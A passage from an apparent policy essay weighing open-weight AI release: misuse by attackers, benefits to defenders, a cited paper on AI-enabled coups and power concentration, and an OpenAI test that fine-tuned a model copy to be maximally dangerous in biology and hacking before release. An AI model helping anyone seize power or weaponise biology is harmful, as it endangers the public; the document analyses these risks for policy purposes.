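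These tests measure what models can do, and evidence of real attacks with open models is harder to collect, partly because no company sees how people use them. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software, and independent researchers can study them closely. Published weights also make it harder for a few people to keep advanced abilities to themselves, which is the third danger in the coup paper. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing such abilities with several independent organisations, which would keep some of this protection without giving the abilities to everyone.

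Having fewer leading developers would hardly slow this spread as long as people could still download a model from any developer. Even if every Chinese company stopped publishing, Amazon's Ergo would still be available, and it is only about three months further behind the frontier than their models. For this danger, whether a developer publishes matters more than how many developers there are, although having more developers makes it more likely that one will publish.

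The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. Three extra months might be enough to repair a good deal of software, but vaccines and protective equipment against a new disease could take much longer. So it is safest to find out before publication whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI tested its open-weight model this way in 2025 by training a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copy stayed below the level at which OpenAI requires its strongest safeguards, and the company published the model.
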